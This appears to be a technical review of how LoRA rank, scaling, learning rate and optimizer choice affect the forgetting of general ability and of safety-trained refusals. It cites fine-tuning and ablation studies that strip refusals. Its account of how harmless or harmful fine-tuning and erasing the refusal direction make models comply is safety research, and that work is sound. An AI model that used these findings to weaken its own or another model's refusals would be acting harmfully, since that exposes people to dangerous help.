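# How LoRA rank and update geometry affect the forgetting of safety training

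## LoRA, safety training and how forgetting is measured

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method of fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further to make it better at a particular job. LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, which saves a lot of memory. Often the model has already had safety training, in which its developer taught it to refuse requests for things like bomb-making instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken this behavior even when the new data contain nothing harmful. How much it weakens may depend on the update LoRA makes to the model, particularly on how many directions in weight space the update uses, how large it is along them, and which directions they are.

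### How developers train refusals

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining alone, the model will answer many harmful requests. It learns to refuse them mainly through later training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers collected by the developer. For a harmful prompt, the example answer is a refusal. Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for instance, used a refusal as the better answer in its safety pairs, and chose refusals the model had produced under a special system prompt rather than refusals written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes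 high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers often combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning, which the company used for GPT-5. The reward was the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer earned nothing however helpful it was. Under this scheme, the model can respond safely either by refusing or by giving general information without the dangerous details.

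Safety training methods differ a good deal in how much they reduce harmful answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) started from models that had only been pretrained. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the requests in the StrongREJECT test set. Supervised training on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts reduced this to 34.3%. Training instead with ORPO, a preference method, on a somewhat different mix of data reduced it to 1.2%.

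### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The share of its answers to 330 harmful instructions that got the worst possible harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data raised its share from 5.5% to 31.8%. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, produced somewhat smaller rises in both models. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Training on ten harmful examples for five passes raised the share to 50.0% for Llama and 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

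Those models are old now, and the Llama runs changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, but the effect also occurs in newer models trained with LoRA. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, although the loss of safety was smaller than after training on harmful data.

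Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as arithmetic problems, can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. The cause is probably something about the content or format of the new data rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in Alpaca and Dolly with answers that the Llama model had generated itself, and trained it on those, most of the damage disappeared. Models also seem to keep their ability to recognize harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) compared internal activations before and after harmless fine-tuning and found that harmful and harmless prompts were still clearly separable, but the tendency to comply had grown. "Forgetting" is the standard term for this change, but it is imprecise because the ability to recognize harm seems to remain.

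### The LoRA update

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. Each matrix W takes in a vector x, which represents the text at one point in the model's computation, and returns Wx. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, keeps W fixed and adds a correction:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = γBA

If W has m rows and n columns, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands them to m. The update ΔW can therefore respond to at most r independent directions of input and change the output along at most r directions. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the model at first behaves as before. After training, the user can add γBA to W and run the model at its normal speed.

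Full fine-tuning of a 4096 × 4096 matrix trains all 16,777,216 entries. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters for LoRA as r(m + n). At r = 16 that is 16 × 8192 = 131,072, or 0.78% of the full matrix, and at r = 64 it is 3.1%. An adapter with very few parameters can still change W drastically along the few directions it has.

The size of the effect depends partly on the scaling factor γ, which is usually set to α/r, where r is the rank and α is a number the user picks. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), some people fix α at 32 or 64 whatever the rank, and others set α = r or α = 2r, which holds γ at 1 or 2. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued for replacing α/r with α/√r, a variant called rsLoRA.

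The square root comes from the first training step. Because B starts at zero, one step of plain gradient descent gives B a value proportional to γ and to the transpose of A. The update γBA therefore contains γ² and the product AᵀA, whose typical size grows in proportion to r, so the size of the update is proportional to γ²r. This stays constant across ranks only if γ shrinks like 1/√r. With γ = α/r, the update shrinks as the rank increases, and high-rank adapters learn too slowly. In Kalajdzievski's experiments on Llama 2, ranks from 4 to 2048 all reached about the same loss under α/r, while higher ranks did better under α/√r.

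The calculation is different for Adam, the family of optimizers most people use, because Adam rescales each step so that its size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. One of the two factors of γ therefore drops out, the update grows like γr, and setting γ to 1/r keeps the update's size steady as rank changes. This agrees with Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which found that the 1/r factor makes the best learning rate roughly independent of rank. Kalajdzievski's main runs also used a version of Adam, so part of the gain from rsLoRA may come just from a larger effective step, although a sweep of learning rates at rank 4 did not remove the gap.

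The learning rate sets how far the trainable weights move at each step. Hu and colleagues noted that under Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. In the largest recent sweep of these settings, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that the best LoRA learning rate for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters was about 0.001, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Raising the rank helped up to about 64, and α = 32 was best throughout.

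The user also chooses the target modules, which are the matrices that get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Thinking Machines found that this performs worse than adapting other layers as well, even with the same number of trainable parameters. O'Neill and colleagues put adapters on all the linear layers. Rank alone is therefore an incomplete description of a LoRA run, because rank-16 updates to a few attention matrices are quite different from rank-16 updates to every matrix in the model.

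### Singular values and stable rank

Rank limits how many directions an update can use. To see how the update uses them, researchers use singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a non-negative number σ (the singular value), and sends the result along one output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum.

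The 2 × 2 matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These are its two singular directions, and its singular values are 3 and 1. The input and output directions coincide here because M is symmetric, but in general they differ. Dropping the piece with singular value 1 leaves a rank-1 matrix with 1.5 in every position, and no other rank-1 matrix is closer to M.

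The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm are two common measures of a matrix's size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. For M, it is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is 3 for M. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, or 10/9 ≈ 1.1 for M. It is low when a few directions dominate, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

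The difference matters for adapters because updates of the same overall size can have very different shapes. The three updates below each have a Frobenius norm of 4.

| Update | Singular values | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 4 | 1 | 16/16 = 1 |
| Evenly spread | sixteen, each 1 | 16 | 16/1 = 16 |
| Uneven | 3, then fifteen of about 0.68 | 16 | 16/9 ≈ 1.8 |

Averaged over random inputs, all three updates change a layer's output by the same amount, but their effects on a particular input may differ. For an input exactly along its strongest direction, the concentrated update changes the output four times as much as the evenly spread update could. It doesn't change the output at all for an input perpendicular to that direction. The uneven update has a nominal rank of 16 but behaves much more like the concentrated one.

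Real updates tend to be uneven. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fully fine-tuned the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and examined ΔW. The update used 97% of the available directions, counting every singular value above 1% of the largest. But its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of a random matrix of the same shape, because a few directions were strong and many were weak. This concentration is not evidence of alignment, since training on Wikipedia gave much the same shape and training on text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated update. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* decomposed the whole fine-tuned matrix instead of ΔW and identified "intruder dimensions", strong new singular vectors that LoRA introduces.

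### Scoring what a model forgets

The oldest measure of forgetting is perplexity on general text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each actual next token. A model that gave each of those tokens a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If perplexity on Wikipedia articles, for example, rises after fine-tuning, the model has become worse at predicting ordinary language. The other standard measure is benchmark accuracy, which compares the share of questions the model gets right before and after fine-tuning on tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming.

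Neither perplexity nor accuracy measures safety. Ordinary text contains few harmful requests, so a model could stop refusing altogether with hardly any effect on its perplexity. Qi and colleagues found that the models whose safety training they had removed kept their abilities on harmless tasks, and did slightly better on some. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained several models on GSM8K with LoRA. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 46% to 68% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 73% for Qwen3-4B, but the share of harmful answers to unsafe prompts rose from 5.1% to 6.9% in the Llama model and fell from 27.0% to 8.5% in the Qwen model.

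The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. Judge-rated harmfulness is based on the content of the answers. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and reported both the average score and the share of answers that scored 5. ASR and judge-rated harmfulness can disagree, since a model may respond to a dangerous question with something harmless. Papers also use these terms differently. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, report an ASR but compute it with a classifier of unsafe content. Percentages from different papers are seldom comparable.

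A model can reach an ASR of zero by refusing every prompt, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refuses. Nguyen and colleagues found that supervised safety training raised Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal from 6.0% to 59.6%.

Results also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues found that the same recipe, four passes over Dolly with LoRA, could leave Llama-3.2-1B complying with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed. A gap of a few points between two ranks, with one run each, is therefore weak evidence. The choice of test set can even reverse a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that GSM8K training made Llama-3.1-8B safer on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Automated judges also make errors.

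### Rank, strength and direction

Some researchers examine a model's internal activations as well as its answers. Subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts gives a vector called the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that erasing this direction from the activations makes chat models answer harmful requests, and that adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Du, Fan and colleagues found in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) that the refusal direction drifts during fine-tuning, most sharply early on.

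All of this leaves three questions about LoRA and safety.

Adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 might weaken refusals by different amounts, but a fair comparison is difficult because changing the rank can also change the multiplier γ. A user who holds α at 32 and raises r from 8 to 64 cuts γ from 4 to 0.5, so any difference in refusals could come from the extra directions or from the smaller multiplier.

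The scaling factor, the learning rate and the number of steps all help determine how far the weights move. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers after training on Alpaca, an early hint that this distance affects how much safety training is forgotten. They used full fine-tuning, so their result does not settle what happens when the update is limited to a few directions, as it is in LoRA.

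Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, treat how far a model moves and the direction it moves in as separate choices. They found that changing which layers could train was enough to turn a failed fine-tuning run into a successful one, though they tested reasoning and general ability rather than safety. The corresponding idea for safety is that refusals depend heavily on a few directions in weight space, so a small update along those directions does more damage than a large one elsewhere. The refusal direction alone does not settle whether this is true, because it is a direction in activation space and ΔW is a change in weights. The two are related through the product ΔWx, the shift that an update causes in a layer's output for an input x. Where that output feeds directly into the activations, even a large update leaves the activations' component along the refusal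 direction unchanged at that point if ΔWx is perpendicular to that direction.

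## Rank and learning-rate sweeps on general forgetting

Several groups have varied the rank, learning rate or optimizer during fine-tuning and measured how much general ability the model lost. None of these experiments tested refusals, but they are a good place to start because it is also hard to separate the effect of rank from the strength of the update when comparing refusals across ranks.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning in 2024

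In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using both continued pretraining and instruction tuning for each subject. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used 1 to 16 passes over a set of questions and answers, with 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. They ran full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on all the attention and feedforward matrices and α = 2r, and swept the learning rate for each method.

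They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and with GSM8K. They measured forgetting with the model's average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday event. In WinoGrande, it works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge, it answers school science questions. The table gives this average after training, so a higher number means less forgetting.

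| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.414 | 0.509 (r = 64) |
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 (r = 256) |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.559 | 0.567 (r = 256) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 (r = 256) |

Full fine-tuning caused far more forgetting than LoRA on code, but on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Higher ranks generally caused more forgetting.

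LoRA also learned more at higher ranks. After four passes over the programming questions, the HumanEval score was 0.358 at rank 16, 0.417 at rank 64 and 0.498 at rank 256. Full fine-tuning reached 0.497 after eight passes. The top row of the table therefore compares a method that learned programming well with one that learned it less well.

Biderman and colleagues noted that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so they tested whether LoRA keeps more general ability than full fine-tuning for the same amount of new skill. The answer depended on the dataset. On the programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less. On the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning had a slightly better tradeoff. They suggested adjusting rank to balance learning against forgetting.

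### What a lower learning rate does

The learning rate is another such setting. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rates that gave the best scores on the new task. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) also compared them at the other learning rates and reached a different conclusion.

They first pretrained GPT-2-small models, with about 123 million parameters, on 8 billion tokens of web text, so that they could measure forgetting directly as the rise in loss on that text. They then fine-tuned the models on MetaMathQA, the same mathematics questions that Biderman and colleagues had used. They ran full fine-tuning at four learning rates, and LoRA at five learning rates for each of the ranks 4, 8, 32 and 128, again with α = 2r. They evaluated each run every 300 steps, and for each method they plotted the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of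 that method beat on both learning and forgetting. For every LoRA checkpoint, there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much.

The result was the same for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on MetaMathQA, with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. However, when Liu and colleagues kept only the run that learned the most for each method, they reproduced the 2024 finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also learns less and forgets less, but in these experiments it learned more than LoRA for the same retention.

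The 7B test by Liu and colleagues doesn't overturn all of the 2024 results. It used only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning somewhat better. LoRA's clear advantage in 2024 was on code, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat that comparison at 7B.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also supports the idea that the learning rate has a large effect on forgetting, though its models had only 6 million parameters. The models trained on English text until they reached a fixed loss, then on Spanish text until they reached the same loss. Differences in how much Spanish they learned therefore can't explain differences in how much English they lost. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning on Spanish preserved more English, but the benefit shrank as the rate fell further, and the slower runs needed more steps.

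*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-14B, a model more than two thousand times larger. Well-chosen settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting, while learning rates above a critical threshold caused catastrophic losses. However, three passes at a lower learning rate still gained less than two passes at a higher one.

Studies disagree about how much a low learning rate limits learning of the new task. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that a small fixed rate severely hurt performance on the new task. It proposes varying the rate during training instead, with smaller steps on batches where the model's loss is high. The right rate may also depend on how the base model was pretrained. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), pretraining at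 lower learning rates leaves a model in a sharper region of the loss, where a small change to the weights raises the loss more. Such a model forgets more at the same fine-tuning rate.

Liu and colleagues also derived an approximation that helps explain why strength matters so much. At the end of pretraining, the model is close to a minimum of its pretraining loss, so the slope there is about zero. The loss added by a small change in the weights then depends mostly on the curvature. After some further simplification, the added loss from changing one matrix is proportional to

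½ E‖ΔWx‖²

where x is the input to that matrix when the model reads pretraining text, and E is the average over that text. Doubling ΔW quadruples this quantity. Rank doesn't appear in it at all. A rank-1 update along a direction that ordinary inputs often use could cost the model a lot, and a rank-64 update perpendicular to all those inputs would cost it nothing. Rank can matter only through the updates it makes possible or likely. The approximation holds for small updates and for the pretraining loss, so it needn't carry over to behavior that the model learned later.

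### Muon and the shape of the update

Rank caps the number of directions an update can use, but the optimizer influences how many it actually uses. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Muon, a newer optimizer used to pretrain large models such as Kimi K2, works on the gradient matrix as a whole. If a running average of the gradients has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon takes a step along approximately UVᵀ. This keeps the singular directions but makes the singular values about equal, so each step is about the same size in every direction. Switching between Adam and Muon is therefore a way to change the shape of the update while keeping the rank r fixed.

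In *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods*, Sincari, Gheorghe and Barbalau (2026) trained T5-Large on four text-classification tasks in sequence, using rank-8 adapters and merging each one into the weights before starting the next. They computed the stable rank of the change in BA from one step to the next. It was between 1.4 and 1.8 with AdamW, depending on which of three training methods they used, and about 7 with Muon.

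With plain LoRA, Muon's steps were 0.91 times as large as AdamW's, and accuracy on each task just after training was about 83% with both. But by the end of the sequence, accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 9.7 points under AdamW and 2.7 under Muon. This is fairly direct evidence that the shape of an update can affect forgetting when rank, step size and accuracy just after training are nearly equal. Muon did not reduce forgetting on TRACE, a more varied sequence of eight tasks, where forgetting was below one point with either optimizer.

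In contrast, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that Muon caused more forgetting than Adam. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on 100,000 examples from MetaMathQA and measured forgetting on five tests of commonsense and science, on which the original model averaged 63.5%. The LoRA runs used rank 8. The last column gives the distance between the old and new weights, relative to Adam with the same kind of fine-tuning.

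| Method | GSM8K | General tests | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, Adam | 61.7% | 56.8% | 1.00 |
| Full fine-tuning, Muon | 57.4% | 55.4% | 2.37 |
| LoRA, Adam | 59.6% | 57.7% | 1.00 |
| LoRA, Muon | 59.6% | 56.9% | 0.83 |

In full fine-tuning, Muon moved the weights more than twice as far as Adam, which may be enough to explain the extra forgetting. This does not explain the LoRA result, where Muon moved the weights less than Adam, learned as much mathematics and still scored 0.8 points lower on the general tests. The gap is small and could be partly noise, although the figures are averages over three seeds.

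The two papers measure different kinds of forgetting, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Qu and colleagues measured the loss of abilities that Llama 2 had acquired in pretraining. That pretraining used Adam, so fine-tuning with Adam had the advantage of matching the earlier training. Sincari and colleagues measured forgetting of tasks that the model had learned earlier in the same fine-tuning sequence. Each sequence used one optimizer throughout, so neither optimizer had that advantage.

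When Liu and colleagues fully fine-tuned their GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon, each model showed the better tradeoff between learning the new task and forgetting when the optimizer matched the one used in pretraining. They attribute this to the optimizer's effect on the model's activations. AdamW, for example, produces sparser inputs to each layer than Muon does. In their account, an update from the same kind of optimizer fits those activations better, and so makes ‖ΔWx‖ smaller for the same progress on the new task. If this is right, whether spreading an update over more directions is harmful depends on how those directions relate to what the model already knows.

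### Why rank and learning rate are hard to separate

Two results on how the best learning rate varies with rank appear to conflict. Thinking Machines reported that it was nearly independent of rank, changing by less than a factor of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512. Qu and colleagues found that their best rate for Adam on mathematics fell from 0.001 to 0.00007, a factor of 14, across ranks from 2 to 512.

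The difference is in the scaling factor γ. Thinking Machines fixed α at 32, while Qu and colleagues set α = 2r, which kept γ at 2. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives how this choice should affect the best learning rate. It uses a simplified form of Adam that moves every trainable entry by exactly the learning rate η at each step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

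For a layer with n inputs and the usual starting values of A and B, the argument goes as follows.

1. A turns the n inputs into r numbers. Each training step moves every entry of A by η. The signs of these moves line up with the signs of the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling, and each of the r numbers shifts by an amount proportional to ηn.
2. B multiplies each of the r numbers by a weight that has itself moved by about η, and adds up the r results. This gives r × η × ηn, or rnη².
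3. The scaling factor multiplies the total, so the layer's output shifts by an amount proportional to γrnη².

At lower learning rates, A has hardly moved from its random starting values, and the shift is proportional to γrη. In both cases, the shift grows in proportion to γr at a fixed learning rate, as in the first-step calculation for Adam.

A good learning rate makes the shift large enough for the model to learn but small enough to keep training stable. To keep γrnη² constant as the rank changes, η has to be proportional to 1/√(γr). If γ is proportional to 1/r, the two effects of rank cancel and the best learning rate stays the same. If γ is constant, the best rate falls as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank halves it. With rsLoRA's α/√r scaling, the best rate falls more slowly, as 1/r^(1/4).

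Thinking Machines saw the first of these cases in practice. With γ = 32/r, the early learning curves at different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank.

We can test the constant-γ case with the measurements of Qu and colleagues. Their ranks run from 2 to 512, a factor of 256, so the theory predicts that the best learning rate falls by a factor of √256 = 16. The table below compares their best learning rates for Adam with predictions scaled from 0.0005, their best rate at rank 8 on both datasets. Learning rates in the table are in units of 0.0001.

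| Rank | Predicted | Best on mathematics | Best on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 10 | 7 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 | 1.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 128 | 1.3 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 512 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

The fit is good for a coarse grid of learning rates and a theory that describes the limit of large ranks and wide layers, but it isn't exact. The best rate on code fell by a factor of 10 instead of 16, and in a similar sweep on classifying images of cars it fell by a factor of about 33. The best rate at the lowest ranks, 0.001, was also the highest that Qu and colleagues tried for mathematics and code, so the true fall on those tasks may be larger.

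Chen and colleagues ran sweeps on language, vision and image-generation models and found the predicted patterns, including when γ was fixed at 2. With γ = 1/r, the best learning rates at different ranks were usually within a factor of 2 of each other. The starting values also matter. When B starts random and A at zero, with γ = 1, the best rate hardly depends on rank and is close to that for full fine-tuning.

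So the results of Thinking Machines and of Qu and colleagues are compatible. But this explanation is about how well a model learns, since neither Thinking Machines nor Chen and colleagues measured forgetting. A learning rate that works equally well for the new task at two ranks might still cause different amounts of forgetting.

### Sweeping rank at one learning rate

Suppose someone trains adapters of rank 8 and rank 128 with α = 2r and a learning rate of 0.0005, and the rank-128 model forgets more. The larger adapter has more directions available, but its γr is also 16 times larger, so each step early in training changes a layer's output far more. In the mathematics column above, 0.0005 is the best learning rate for rank 8 and five times the best rate for rank 128. The extra forgetting could come from the added directions, the excessive learning rate, or both.

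Qu and colleagues swept LoRA rank, using the best learning rate for each rank when they measured performance on the new task but a fixed one when they measured forgetting, to keep the comparison fair. With Adam, forgetting rose steadily with rank, and rapidly beyond ranks of about 32 to 64. They presumably kept α = 2r here, as in their other rank experiments. If so, update strength rose with rank, and the curve doesn't separate their effects.

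With Muon, by contrast, forgetting in the same sweep first fell as the rank rose, and began to climb only beyond moderate ranks. Higher rank therefore doesn't always mean more forgetting, even at a fixed learning rate. Qu and colleagues suggest that very small adapters have too little capacity to learn the task without disrupting the model's existing knowledge.

The 2024 ordering by rank has a similar weakness, since Biderman and colleagues also used α = 2r. Under Chen and colleagues' theory, the best learning rate at rank 256 should be about a quarter of that at rank 16. Unless Biderman and colleagues reduced the learning rate by about that factor, their higher-rank adapters were also making stronger updates.

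A sweep at one learning rate is still useful to someone with a fixed recipe, because it shows what will happen if they change only the rank. It is more informative when γ is proportional to 1/r, because a single learning rate is then close to the best one at every rank, and the runs start out almost identically. Thinking Machines found that the learning curves for ranks 16 and 256 drifted apart only gradually. A difference in forgetting that appeared late in such runs would be better evidence for an effect of rank itself, although the larger adapter might also have learned more by then.

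A single learning rate is a worse basis for comparing different methods. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so any shared rate will suit one of them badly. Variants of LoRA can also need different rates. *Learning Rate Matters* examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. With the rate tuned separately for ordinary LoRA and nine variants, the best scores on the new tasks were within 1–2% of each other. PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter from the strongest singular directions of W, needed about a tenth of ordinary LoRA's learning rate. At ordinary LoRA's best rate, PiSSA might well appear to forget more simply because its steps were too large.

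A better test of rank sweeps the learning rate at every rank and compares forgetting between models that have learned the new task equally well. Researchers can also measure the size of ΔW directly, as work on intruder dimensions and critical strength does, instead of inferring it from the settings. Liu and colleagues came close to the first design with their GPT-2 models and found that larger LoRA ranks generally gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting, the reverse of what the fixed-learning-rate sweep with Adam seems to imply. Those models were very small by current standards, so the finding may not hold for larger ones. Even so, it means that a rise in forgetting with rank at one learning rate is weak evidence that low rank protects a model.

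## Sweeps that measure refusal of harmful requests

The sweeps described so far measured general ability, which can remain stable while refusals weaken. A few groups have run similar sweeps and scored the models' answers to harmful requests. They mostly varied the learning rate, batch size and length of training, so there is much less evidence about rank.

### Better settings for full fine-tuning

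Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argued that much of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poor training settings. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, starting from the settings of Qi and colleagues, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 8 examples per GPU. They then varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and gradient accumulation, which sums the gradients from several batches before each weight update and so works much like a larger batch.

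In the safety test, each model received 520 harmful requests. An answer counted as an attack success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot" or "unethical". GPT-4o also rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A separate test, MT-Bench, checked that the models had learned to follow instructions. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10.

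| Training data | Method | ASR | Harmfulness rating | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Default settings | 15.96% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.62% | 1.34 | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 1.02 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Default settings | 18.46% | 1.63 | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 8.08% | 1.34 | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 1.05 | 5.38 |

On Dolly, tuning the settings reduced the number of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 83 to 24. Kim and colleagues ran the gentler settings for more passes to make up for slower learning. The MT-Bench score rose slightly on Dolly, which suggests that the model's refusals there did not improve because it learned less. The score fell slightly on Alpaca.

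Tuning also lowered the ASR of two other models trained on Dolly, from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. However, all three tuned models did worse on complicated but harmless prompts from a jailbreak test set (Llama's score fell from 80.5% to 74.8%), so part of the gain in safety may be over-refusal.

The effect of longer training depended on the learning rate. At 0.00005, the attack success rate (ASR) was high early in training and stayed high. At 0.00002, it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with more passes over the training data.

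The data mattered at least as much as the training settings. When Kim and colleagues trained the Llama model on ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, the ASR was 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000. A learning rate that damages safety on one harmless dataset may therefore have almost no effect on safety with another.

### Distance and direction

Kim and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to how far the weights move. Among their fine-tuned models, those farther from the original weights tended to have a higher ASR. This correlation doesn't establish that distance is the cause, because a run that moves the weights farther may also move them in a different direction.

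In another experiment, they changed only the distance from the original weights by mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. This multiplies ΔW by a number below 1 without changing its rank or directions. An equal mix reduced the ASR, while the MT-Bench score stayed fairly steady. For a given update, strength therefore affects safety more than it affects the ability to follow instructions.

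They also added random noise to the original weights. As the noise increased, the model stopped refusing harmful requests while its MT-Bench score was still declining slowly. Random noise favors no particular direction, so refusals seem fragile in general. They could still be even more fragile along a few directions, which this result doesn't rule out.

Some of the same group's other results don't fit an account based on distance alone. They compared two ways of restraining the update:

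- L2 regularization adds a penalty for large changes to the weights, whatever their direction.
- A-GEM keeps a set of safety examples and restricts each training step so that it should not raise the loss on them. It therefore restrains the update only in directions that harm performance on those examples.

On Dolly, both methods ended with an MT-Bench score of 3.81, but the ASR was 14.4% with L2 regularization and 0.6% with A-GEM. On Alpaca, the scores were 4.13 and 4.16, and the ASRs were 18.5% and 2.3%. So at similar usefulness, restraining the direction of updates preserved refusals far better than restraining their size. However, A-GEM benefited from extra safety data, and a stronger L2 penalty might have protected refusals better while reducing usefulness further.

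The lowest ASRs in the table above come from an exponential moving average of the weights. After each training step t, it combines the previous average θ̄ with the current weights θ:

θ̄ₜ = η θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η) θₜ

Kim and colleagues say that this averaging retains safety knowledge from the original model, but their formula makes that explanation doubtful. Their best results on Dolly used η = 0.25, which makes the original weights' share of the average 0.25^t after t steps, or less than one in a million after ten. The average should therefore be almost identical to the latest weights. If their code instead feeds the average back into training, each step becomes a quarter smaller, as it would with a modest cut in the learning rate. Neither reading easily explains a fall in ASR from 16% to 2.7%. The method may well work, but the reason is unclear.

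### Where the harm levels off

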